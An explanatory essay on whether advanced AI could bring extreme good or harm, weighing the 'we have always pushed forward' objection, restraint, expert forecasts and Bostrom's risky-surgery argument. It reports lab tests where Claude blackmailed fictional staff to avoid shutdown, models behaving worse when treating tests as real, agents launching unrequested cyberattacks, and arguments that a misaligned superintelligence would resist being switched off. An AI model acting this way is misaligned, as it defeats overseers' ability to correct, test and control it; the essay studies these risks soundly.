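# Utopian and catastrophic outcomes from AI, and the objection that humanity has always pushed forward

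## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing programs, diagnosing illness or proving theorems. The leading AI companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, according to *The Problem* (2024) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI. Two claims often come up together in the public argument over whether to build such systems, and how fast. The first, about outcomes, is that advanced AI could turn out far better, or far worse, than any earlier technology. The second, about history, is that people have always pushed forward with risky technologies, so restraint with this one is impossible, unnecessary or unwise. The claim about history is called the *precedent objection*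 when someone uses it to answer calls for caution.

*Advanced AI* is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" for something more capable than advanced AI as defined here. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A terrorist attack that killed millions with AI's help would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity could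 recover from it.

The physicist Stephen Hawking stated the claim about outcomes in October 2016, at the opening of a research centre on the future of intelligence. Hawking said powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. The transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* gives the reasoning. Hawking saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so computers could in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. Hawking argued that human intelligence had produced everything in civilisation, and that much greater intelligence might end disease and poverty. But AI might also give the few new ways to oppress the many, or produce a machine whose will conflicts with people's.

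People who know the field well disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. According to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. Although the two often appear together, Huang's answer differs from the precedent objection, because someone who is sure there is no danger has no need to appeal to precedent. The precedent objection is for people who grant that there is some danger and expect, or want, the work to go on anyway.

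The objection is often made offhandedly. When Amodei wrote in January 2026 that humanity might lack the maturity to handle what it was about to build, Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be ‘Mature’ Enough for Advanced AI* carried the subheading "When has that ever stopped us?" The question could be a forecast, a boast or a complaint.

### From Joy's essay to the present debate

A convenient starting point for the modern argument is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Bill Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and he was not opposed to technology. He wrote the essay after a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil left him uneasy. Kurzweil expected people to gain near immortality by merging with machines. The essay is about genetic engineering, nanotechnology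 (building things atom by atom) and robotics, in which Joy included intelligent machines, which he thought possible by about 2030.

Joy granted that each field held "untold promise", including cures for most diseases and longer lives, but saw danger in a combination of features that nuclear weapons had lacked. The products could copy themselves, so one accident could spread. Knowledge alone might be enough to make them, without rare materials or large plants, which put them within reach of small groups. Companies were also developing them for profit, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories. Joy rejected two ways out, settling space and building defensive shields, because people who fled might take their problems with them and the shields would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. That left *relinquishment*, which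 Joy described as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's call for relinquishment, the first famous one, also drew on history, and he found precedents both for continuing and for stopping. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, started because they feared Hitler would get one first, and they continued after Germany's defeat, which Joy attributed mostly to momentum. But the United States had also given up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions, and Joy called that a "shining example" of what he wanted.

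Kurzweil (2000) replied in October of the same year. *Promise and Peril* held that the developments were inevitable and that the sensible response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Much of the later debate repeats that exchange with AI as its main subject.

For years few people outside the field paid it much attention. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* briefly alarmed Elon Musk and Bill Gates in 2014, after which "the world rolled on". By September 2026, he writes, the alarm had spread to senators, foreign ministries and stock markets.

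The question was still unsettled in 2026, when Amodei himself changed his position on slowing AI. In the January essay, he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He hoped at most for a slight moderation, which he thought democracies could manage if they denied advanced chips to their rivals. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The historical precedents available to him had not changed since January.

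### Four readings of the precedent objection

"We have always pushed forward" can mean at least four things.

1. It can be a prediction that somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone else decides. Amodei made one in January, writing that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor.
2. It can be an induction: pushing forward has gone well so far, so it will probably go well again. Rikki Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reassures readers that technology has made lives better.
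3. It can be a competitive claim that if we stop, others will not. President Trump answered the September call for a slowdown by saying that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026).
4. It can be a norm, that we ought to push forward. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb, said in November 1945 that a scientist must hold knowledge, and the power it gives, to be "of intrinsic value to humanity" and be "willing to take the consequences", a remark that Joy quotes.

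These claims need different evidence, but people often confuse them. Amodei based the prediction on the recipe for powerful AI being simple and the prize enormous. Those are good reasons to expect that someone will build it, but no reason to expect that it will go well, and the same essay ends with the possibility that humanity succumbs to "slavery and destruction". Likewise, the induction relies on a long run of inventions that improved people's lives, which is very little evidence about whether the societies that adopted them could have refused.

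A single historical case can support one reading and weaken another. If a country gives up a useful technology and comes to regret it, the case weakens the prediction, because the country did hold back, but supports the norm, because it should not have. If several countries build a weapon and escape disaster by luck, the case supports the prediction, because they built it, but weakens the induction, because the good outcome depended on luck. Whether people *can* hold back is a separate question from whether they would be *wise* to, and a list of technologies that people built is evidence only about the first. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, drew a similar distinction in Axios' *The AI crossroads*, a 2018 article about a survey of technology experts, when he said that people should ask what they will choose to do rather than what will happen.

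The competitive claim, unlike the others, is conditional. It gives a reason to continue only if rivals would continue too, so it is as much an argument for a treaty as an argument against stopping. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Amodei was prepared to support a pause in developing the most capable AI, provided it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, and good verification would satisfy someone whose only objection to stopping is competitive. It would not satisfy someone who holds Oppenheimer's norm, who would see a well-enforced treaty against knowledge as worse than a poorly enforced one. The competitive claim also depends on the claim about outcomes, because being first is worth a great deal if the winner can control what it has built,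 but nothing if that system destroys the winner.

History alone cannot establish the norm, because the norm rests on a judgment about what matters. Oppenheimer's version rests on the worth of knowledge. Another version rests on benefits. Jeff Jarvis, who directed a journalism centre at the City University of New York, said in the same 2018 survey that the biggest worry was a moral panic that would cut people off from what AI could do for them. Evidence can count against Jarvis's version, since large enough expected harms would outweigh the benefits. Oppenheimer's version is harder to challenge with evidence, but a scientist who is willing to take the consequences has usually assumed that someone will survive them. Joy had a fair reply to Oppenheimer's version. He agreed that knowledge is good and that free access to it is a bedrock value, but said that if its unlimited pursuit puts everyone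 in danger of extinction, common sense demands that people re-examine even those beliefs.

Critics object most to the prediction. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology leaders for spreading a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep humanity safe from it. He may be right about their motives, but a self-serving forecast can still be correct. Dave Karpf (2026) makes a stronger argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation changes where that is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. This counts against the idea that no decision could make a difference, but not against the weaker prediction that somebody will build advanced AI eventually. How much that weaker prediction matters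 depends on what kind of restraint is being proposed.

### Delay, pause and relinquishment

*Restraint* is deliberately not developing, or not using, a technology that one could pursue. Many late inventions therefore don't count as examples of restraint. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on whether societies can hold technologies back, mentions the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up weaving. It arrived only in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years, seemingly because nobody had noticed the opportunity sooner. By contrast, inventors and investors in England deliberately avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

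Proposals to restrain AI differ in whether the restraint is temporary or permanent. A *delay* postpones a technology without preventing it. What Amodei calls pacing is a delay, because model training and technical progress continue, but more slowly, in the hope of gaining an extra year or two for alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability. A *conditional pause* stops the work until something specific has happened. Maas describes one possibility, a halt to AI progress until there is overwhelming evidence that someone can align advanced AI and keep it under control. That is a condition for ending a pause, while the one Amodei set in December, that China take part, is a condition for starting one. A pause could have either kind of condition without the other. *Relinquishment* is permanent restraint.

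The forecast that somebody will eventually build advanced AI, even if correct, rules out only relinquishment. It is compatible with a delay of two years or fifty. Historical examples of people who waited are enough to show that a delay is possible, but a conditional pause needs a more demanding example, in which people stopped, agreed on what would count as safe enough, and followed that standard when deciding whether to start again.

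Strictly speaking, nobody can observe relinquishment, because any restraint still in force could end next year. We can only observe restraint that has lasted a long time. The Verfassungsblog essay lists several weapons that have been subject to such restraint, including the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, that was never built. But few people stood to make money from death dust. Joy recognized in 2000 that relinquishment is harder to verify when the forbidden activity is harder to tell from the legitimate one, and the technologies he discussed did not divide neatly into military and commercial ones.

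Which form of restraint someone favours depends heavily on how likely they think alignment is. Maas notes that long-termists, who give great weight to the far future, were among the first to warn about AI, yet have mostly thought that people should eventually build advanced AI, partly because an aligned system could help humanity survive other dangers. For them, relinquishment makes sense only if safe alignment is extremely unlikely. Otherwise, they aim to build advanced AI later, when people are better prepared. Even a sound argument that humanity cannot give up AI for ever would not count against that aim.

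## Why the best and worst outcomes of advanced AI could both be extreme

Hawking's "either the best, or the worst thing" can sound like a refusal to make a forecast, but there is an argument behind it.

1. Advanced AI would make skilled intellectual work cheap and easy to copy. Raising and training a scientist takes more than twenty years. A company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow. A million copies at ten times human speed, the low end of what Amodei assumes, would do ten million years of one person's work every year.
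2. Science and industry are short of that kind of work, so a large new supply would speed both up.
3. The same skills serve almost any aim. Much of what a biologist must know to stop a virus would also help someone who wanted to spread one. An AI system whose goals differed from the ones its developers intended would have those skills too.
4. Some of the early results would be hard to undo. Nobody recovers from extinction, and a dictatorship that no longer needed soldiers or workers might last a very long time. Good results can last as well: smallpox has been gone since the 1970s.

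Advanced AI could make the best outcomes better and the worst outcomes worse because a shortage of skilled people has held back both good and bad projects. Few people can design a drug, which is one reason many diseases have no cure. The shortage of people who can design a pathogen has probably also helped prevent an engineered plague. AI that made expertise widely available would end both shortages. Earlier inventions such as dynamite also had good and bad uses, but they still depended on a limited number of people with the skill to use them.

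The range of possible outcomes narrows if AI remains much less capable than skilled people, or if something other than a shortage of expertise limits science.

### One skill, two uses

Cryptography already offers a small example. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a flaw in HAWK, a digital signature method, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model needed 60 hours, about $100,000 in usage fees and occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that branch of cryptography. The flaw reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.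 Larger versions still could not be broken in practice, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

Researchers and criminals can use the same mathematics to find a flaw like this. If researchers find it before governments adopt a standard, everyone avoids relying on a weak one, but if a criminal finds it in a cipher that banks already use, the criminal can read the banks' messages. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny and might contain weaknesses that AI will soon be able to find.

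It therefore matters a lot who searches first and how long it takes to respond. In a second project, the model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. If checking and repair can happen only at human speed, attackers may have an advantage for a while, even when defenders have the same model.

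### The case for a very good outcome

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He reasoned from an estimate that more than half of biology's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

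Amodei concluded from this that a large supply of talent could produce such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubted that the speedup could reach a hundred times, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. He listed advances that might follow, including reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a reduction of 95% or more in cancer, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

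Amodei admits that he had no rigorous method for making the list, and parts of it are weaker than they look. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but largely because fewer children died. That can't happen a second time, so a further doubling would have to come from slowing ageing. The CRISPR argument also relies on hindsight, since it is much easier to see that a past discovery was overdue than to know how many overdue discoveries remain to be made.

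A panel of specialists expects smaller gains. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from the summer of 2026, the median AI expert put US life expectancy in 2100 at 95 if AI progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. That is a gain of 16 years, whereas Amodei hoped the present lifespan would roughly double far sooner.

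The other potential benefit is greater wealth. In economists' standard models, output depends on capital (machines and buildings), labour and the stock of ideas. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by less, because there are only so many workers to use the new machines, and a society cannot buy more people. If AI can do the workers' jobs, society can buy more labour by buying more AI. The extra output then pays for more AI, some of which does research that makes everything else more productive.

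A simple formula shows why growth might then accelerate. Suppose the growth rate is g = s × Yᵉ, where Y is output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and e reflects how strongly a larger economy speeds up its own research. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant. If e is 0.5, the growth rate doubles whenever output quadruples, so an economy growing at 5% would grow at 10% once it was four times as large, and at 20% once it was sixteen times as large. For any e above zero, the formula gives infinite output on a definite date, so it must stop being accurate before then.

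*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines models of this kind and a strong reason for doubt. Growth may depend more on essential tasks that are hard to improve than on what an economy does well. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, the project would go only ten times faster. Amodei saw the same obstacle in slow-growing cells.

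Amodei thinks sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. He described 20% growth in poor countries as a dream scenario, in which sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person, this would take the full ten years. Over 25 years, an economy would grow to 1.6 times its original size at 2% a year, 3.4 times at 5%, and about 95 times at 20%.

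The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected that, with rapid AI progress, advanced economies would grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For poorer countries, the median forecast was close to 6%, about the same as their growth in the 2000s. Some panellists thought AI would prevent workers from moving into more productive jobs, which is how countries have usually escaped poverty. If they are right, the largest gains will go to countries that are already rich, which is close to the opposite of what Amodei hopes for.

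### The case for a very bad outcome

Of the four main routes to disaster, misalignment is the one that could most directly end in extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold the bleakest view, which is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers do not write an AI model's goals but adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training, and that many different goals could produce that behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, only for their descendants to invent sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to take what people need and to stop them from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be able to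 do both, and that developers, who usually learn by failing and trying again, would not survive the first failure.

Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He thinks people who argue this treat a plausible story about incentives as a proof. He also thinks they wrongly assume that an AI would pursue one goal single-mindedly, whereas today's models pick up a mix of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. But he takes seriously a weaker version of the argument, that training is unpredictable and produces many kinds of odd behaviour, some of which could be persistent, coherent and destructive.

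Amodei's evidence comes mostly from laboratory tests. When Anthropic told its model Claude that it was about to be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible, and other companies' models often did the same. Critics replied that such tests are traps built to produce bad behaviour. That is a fair description, but Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. I think another result he reports is more worrying for anyone relying on safety tests.

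Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internals so that it treated a test as a real situation, and it behaved worse. A model may therefore pass a test only because it detected that it was being tested. The concern has since spread beyond the laboratory, because OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks in 2026 that nobody had asked for.

This dispute matters less than it seems to for how far apart the best and worst outcomes could be. A terrible worst case requires only a real chance that people lose control, and Amodei accepts that as readily as Yudkowsky and Soares do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) focuses on loss of control because it could end in extinction, and a very severe event can deserve attention even if its probability is low. Yudkowsky and Soares, though, think nearly every outcome of building superintelligence with present methods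 is at the bottom of the range, so they do not really describe a wide one.

Misuse is a danger even if AI does exactly what its users ask. Amodei points out that most people who could make a biological weapon are highly trained and have careers to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill. An AI that could coach anyone through the work would make that skill unnecessary. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. Other barriers are also weak. In an MIT study that Amodei cites, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 flu.

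Amodei also gives the best counterargument, which is that most violent people may have little interest in a project that takes months and could infect them. He still wouldn't rely on this, because one exception would be enough for a major attack, which he thinks could kill millions.

A third route is concentration of power. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that automated weapons and surveillance would remove that limit, and that a state with a monopoly on powerful AI could dominate every other state. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies using these tools against their own citizens. He ranks AI companies fourth, by implication including his own. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated that if AI progressed rapidly,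 there would be a roughly 25% chance of two of today's eight largest democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040.

People could also lose their influence gradually, without a coup or an attack. Governments listen to ordinary people partly because the economy cannot run without them. If AI does the work, people lose that leverage. In January 2026 Amodei noted that Elon Musk's fortune, at about $700 billion, was already larger relative to the American economy than John D. Rockefeller's had been, and most of AI's economic effect was still to come. People might also come to let AI systems make their everyday decisions, and live comfortably but with little freedom. A gradual loss of influence would leave more time to react than a sudden takeover, but the need to react may never become obvious.

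Measures against one of these dangers can make another worse. Taking time to work on alignment could let a dictatorship get ahead in AI, and a government determined to stop AI-assisted terrorism might build a surveillance state. Amodei acknowledges both problems and has no clean solution to either.

### Same average, different spread

A wide range of possible outcomes affects the usual way of judging a technology. In a made-up example, 100 stands for how well the world is doing today and 0 for human extinction.

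| Result | Chance with technology A | Chance with technology B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10% |
| 105 | 50% | none |
| 110 | none | 80% |
| 115 | 50% | none |
| 220 | none | 10% |
| **Average result** | **110** | **110** |
| **Standard deviation** | **5** | **49** |

A and B are equally good on average, but the standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is about ten times as large for B. B will most likely bring a modest improvement, but it could also kill everyone. People arguing about AI often misunderstand each other because one is describing the most likely outcome and the other is describing the extremes.

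The average for B is also sensitive to its best result. Raising that result from 220 to 1,000 increases the average to 188, although the chance of extinction does not change. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the related point that two scenarios can differ greatly in growth and welfare even if they have the same "p(doom)", the common shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

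If B's chance of extinction is halved to 5% and the middle result becomes five percentage points likelier, the average rises to 115.5 and the expected gain over today's world grows by more than half. Amodei gives a similar reason for writing more about dangers than benefits. He thinks market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's choices can greatly change the odds of disaster. The averages aren't enough to decide whether anyone should choose B over A, because that depends on how much danger is worth accepting.

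### What experts expect

The largest survey on the question is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

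Of these researchers, 64% gave some probability to both extremes, though even 1% would count. While 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of those optimists, or about a third of the whole sample, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, meaning something like extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. For an extremely good outcome it was 10%, down from 20% in a similar survey in 2016.

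Grace and colleagues also asked about human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment in three different ways. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave it more than a 10% chance. Each respondent saw only one version, but AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* defending the survey that the versions were assigned at random and that everyone also answered a similar question about extremely bad outcomes.

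The survey is dated, because the researchers answered it before most of the progress that has since alarmed people. It also measures the opinions of people who build AI, and building AI is a different skill from forecasting. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, put it at 0.38%.

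Estimates of AI risk can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered a version of the extinction question before the event began. Their average was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers, but people who attend an event about AI risk are not a representative sample. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of a group made up largely of junior AI professionals put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. Learning those ideas might make them worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them.

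The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence on the spread of possible outcomes. It asked a panel about risks in May and June 2026 and about benefits in June and July. The panel gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and for rapid progress.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% | 10% |
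| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Faster progress makes the good forecasts better and the bad ones worse, as we would expect from the argument. These forecasts are medians from separate questions, so they do not show how any one expert would combine them. Losing a tenth of humanity would also be far less severe than extinction.

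### The case for an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute both the utopian and the catastrophic views of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will be important, like electricity and the internet, but that people will absorb it over decades and remain in control of it. A new method has little effect until someone builds a useful product with it and organisations rearrange their work around that product. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs along with the machines. Hospitals, courts and banks also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly.

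Narayanan and Kapoor are equally doubtful about the worst outcomes. They argue that a capable system has only the power people give it, and that companies already know how to limit and monitor powerful machinery. They expect much of people's future work to be supervising AI. They would put defences against misuse close to the target. For example, an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whatever wrote it, whereas the model that wrote it often cannot tell fraud from marketing.

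The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives this view some support. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts gave the highest probability, 35%, to AI ranking with electricity as a technology of the century. They gave another 35% to the two levels above that, which represent changes as large as agriculture or the rise of humans. The panel also thought ordinary disasters were more likely than extraordinary ones. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

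Amodei replies that slow adoption only delays AI's effects. He argues that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that new firms will replace established ones that are slow to adopt it. AI companies also use AI to build better AI without waiting for others to adapt. Anthropic's cryptography results show how fast AI methods can improve. Within a year, models went from failing at the simplest ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these findings did not require changes to any software in use.

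Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that institutions adopt AI slowly also works better against the best outcomes than against the worst. A new vaccine needs trials, factories, clinics and people willing to take it, while a virus spreads by itself. Someone can attack a bank's computers without waiting for the bank to reorganise. If institutions are as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor think, they may delay the benefits for decades but barely reduce some of the dangers. Attackers also face obstacles, such as getting materials and learning laboratory skills that no text can teach, so the dangers would not arrive all at once either. The most important factual disagreement between the two camps is probably over how large those obstacles are.

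Another argument for middling outcomes is that AI could succeed and people could still feel much the same. On a scale from 0 to 10, people worldwide rated their lives 5.44 on average in 2025, and that average has barely moved in over a decade. Most of the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute panel put it at only about 5.5 to 5.6 in 2040, even with rapid progress. Such a small rise is striking alongside ten extra years of life. It may reflect how people answer such questions, since they tend to judge their lives by what they have come to expect. A child who does not die of malaria is better off whether or not the average rises.

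### How far a good outcome may fall short of the best

The philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argue in the essay series *Better Futures* (2025) that a world with health, wealth and freedom could still miss most of the good that is possible. Most accounts of the upside don't go beyond those three benefits. MacAskill and his colleagues distinguish the chance that humanity survives from how well things go if it does, and they think the second has had far too little attention.

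Some arithmetic shows why it might matter how well a surviving civilisation does. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving civilisation achieves a tenth of the best it could. The expected result is 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%. Leaving the risk alone and making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. The figure of a tenth is a guess, and the ratio depends heavily on it.

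The guess is so low because a society can be rich and content and still be badly wrong about something. Prosperous past societies kept slaves and saw little wrong with it. A future one might create vast numbers of digital minds that can suffer and treat them as equipment, or settle early on a poor way of dividing the resources of space. If the value of a future depends on getting many such things right, and one serious mistake can spoil most of it, then few possible futures are very good. Advanced AI might help people notice their mistakes, but it might also help whoever is in charge make them permanent.

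One objection is that this standard is absurdly high. Someone who thinks that a long, free and healthy life for everyone is about as good as things get will rate such a world near 100%, and the large ratio disappears. The low figure is more natural for someone who thinks that value keeps growing with the number of flourishing lives, so that a future confined to one planet loses nearly all the value it could have had. On that view, a comfortable world where everyone was happy would still count as an existential catastrophe if it permanently stayed at a tenth of its potential.

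## Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery: how much danger is worth accepting

Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, which is perfectly safe for anyone who declines to play. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that nobody is safe now. About 170,000 people die every day, and unless medicine improves enormously, everyone else will die too, most within decades. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient could die during the operation, but the disease will be fatal without it, and a successful operation would add many years of better health.

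The argument surprised people who knew Bostrom for *Superintelligence*, the book that alarmed Musk and Gates in 2014. He still thinks AI could kill everyone, but in this paper he takes a *person-affecting view*, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist. On that view, human extinction is terrible because about eight billion people would die, and the absence of later generations does not make it any worse. An *impersonal view* judges a choice by all the value it leads to, including the lives of people not yet born. Much of the disagreement over the paper is about which view to take.

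### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the age of a typical person. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and if that rate never rose with age, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching carries a chance x that everyone dies at once, it raises life expectancy when

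(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general formula uses yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, m₀ and m₁, and the quality of life before and after, q₀ and q₁. Launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

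| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The second row is for a superintelligence that cures many diseases but does not stop ageing. The threshold falls by almost two-thirds, so the 97% figure depends mainly on the 1,400 years. Many people would still refuse to accept a one-in-three risk of killing everyone in return for 20 more years of life each.

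These thresholds are also only break-even points for average lifespan. At 97% risk, nearly all of that average comes from a 3% chance of an extremely long life. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and he later adjusts for this.

A more basic problem is that hardly anyone proposes never building smarter-than-human AI. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for his book with Soares, Yudkowsky says he would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created such minds. He thinks the real choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly. The rest of Bostrom's paper is about that choice.

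### How long to wait

A patient who postpones surgery in the hope of finding a better surgeon risks dying in the meantime. Suppose that a person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AI each year. The person wants the best chance of being alive after a successful AI launch.

| AI risk today | Chance of success if the launch is now | Chance if it is a year from now |
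|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 53.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 88.7% |

When the risk from AI is 50%, a year of research lowers it by five percentage points, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime. When the risk is 10%, a year of research lowers it by only one point, so waiting is a mistake. The benefit and danger of waiting balance when the risk is 20%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes just under nine years to fall to 20%.

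Bostrom's exact formula for the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

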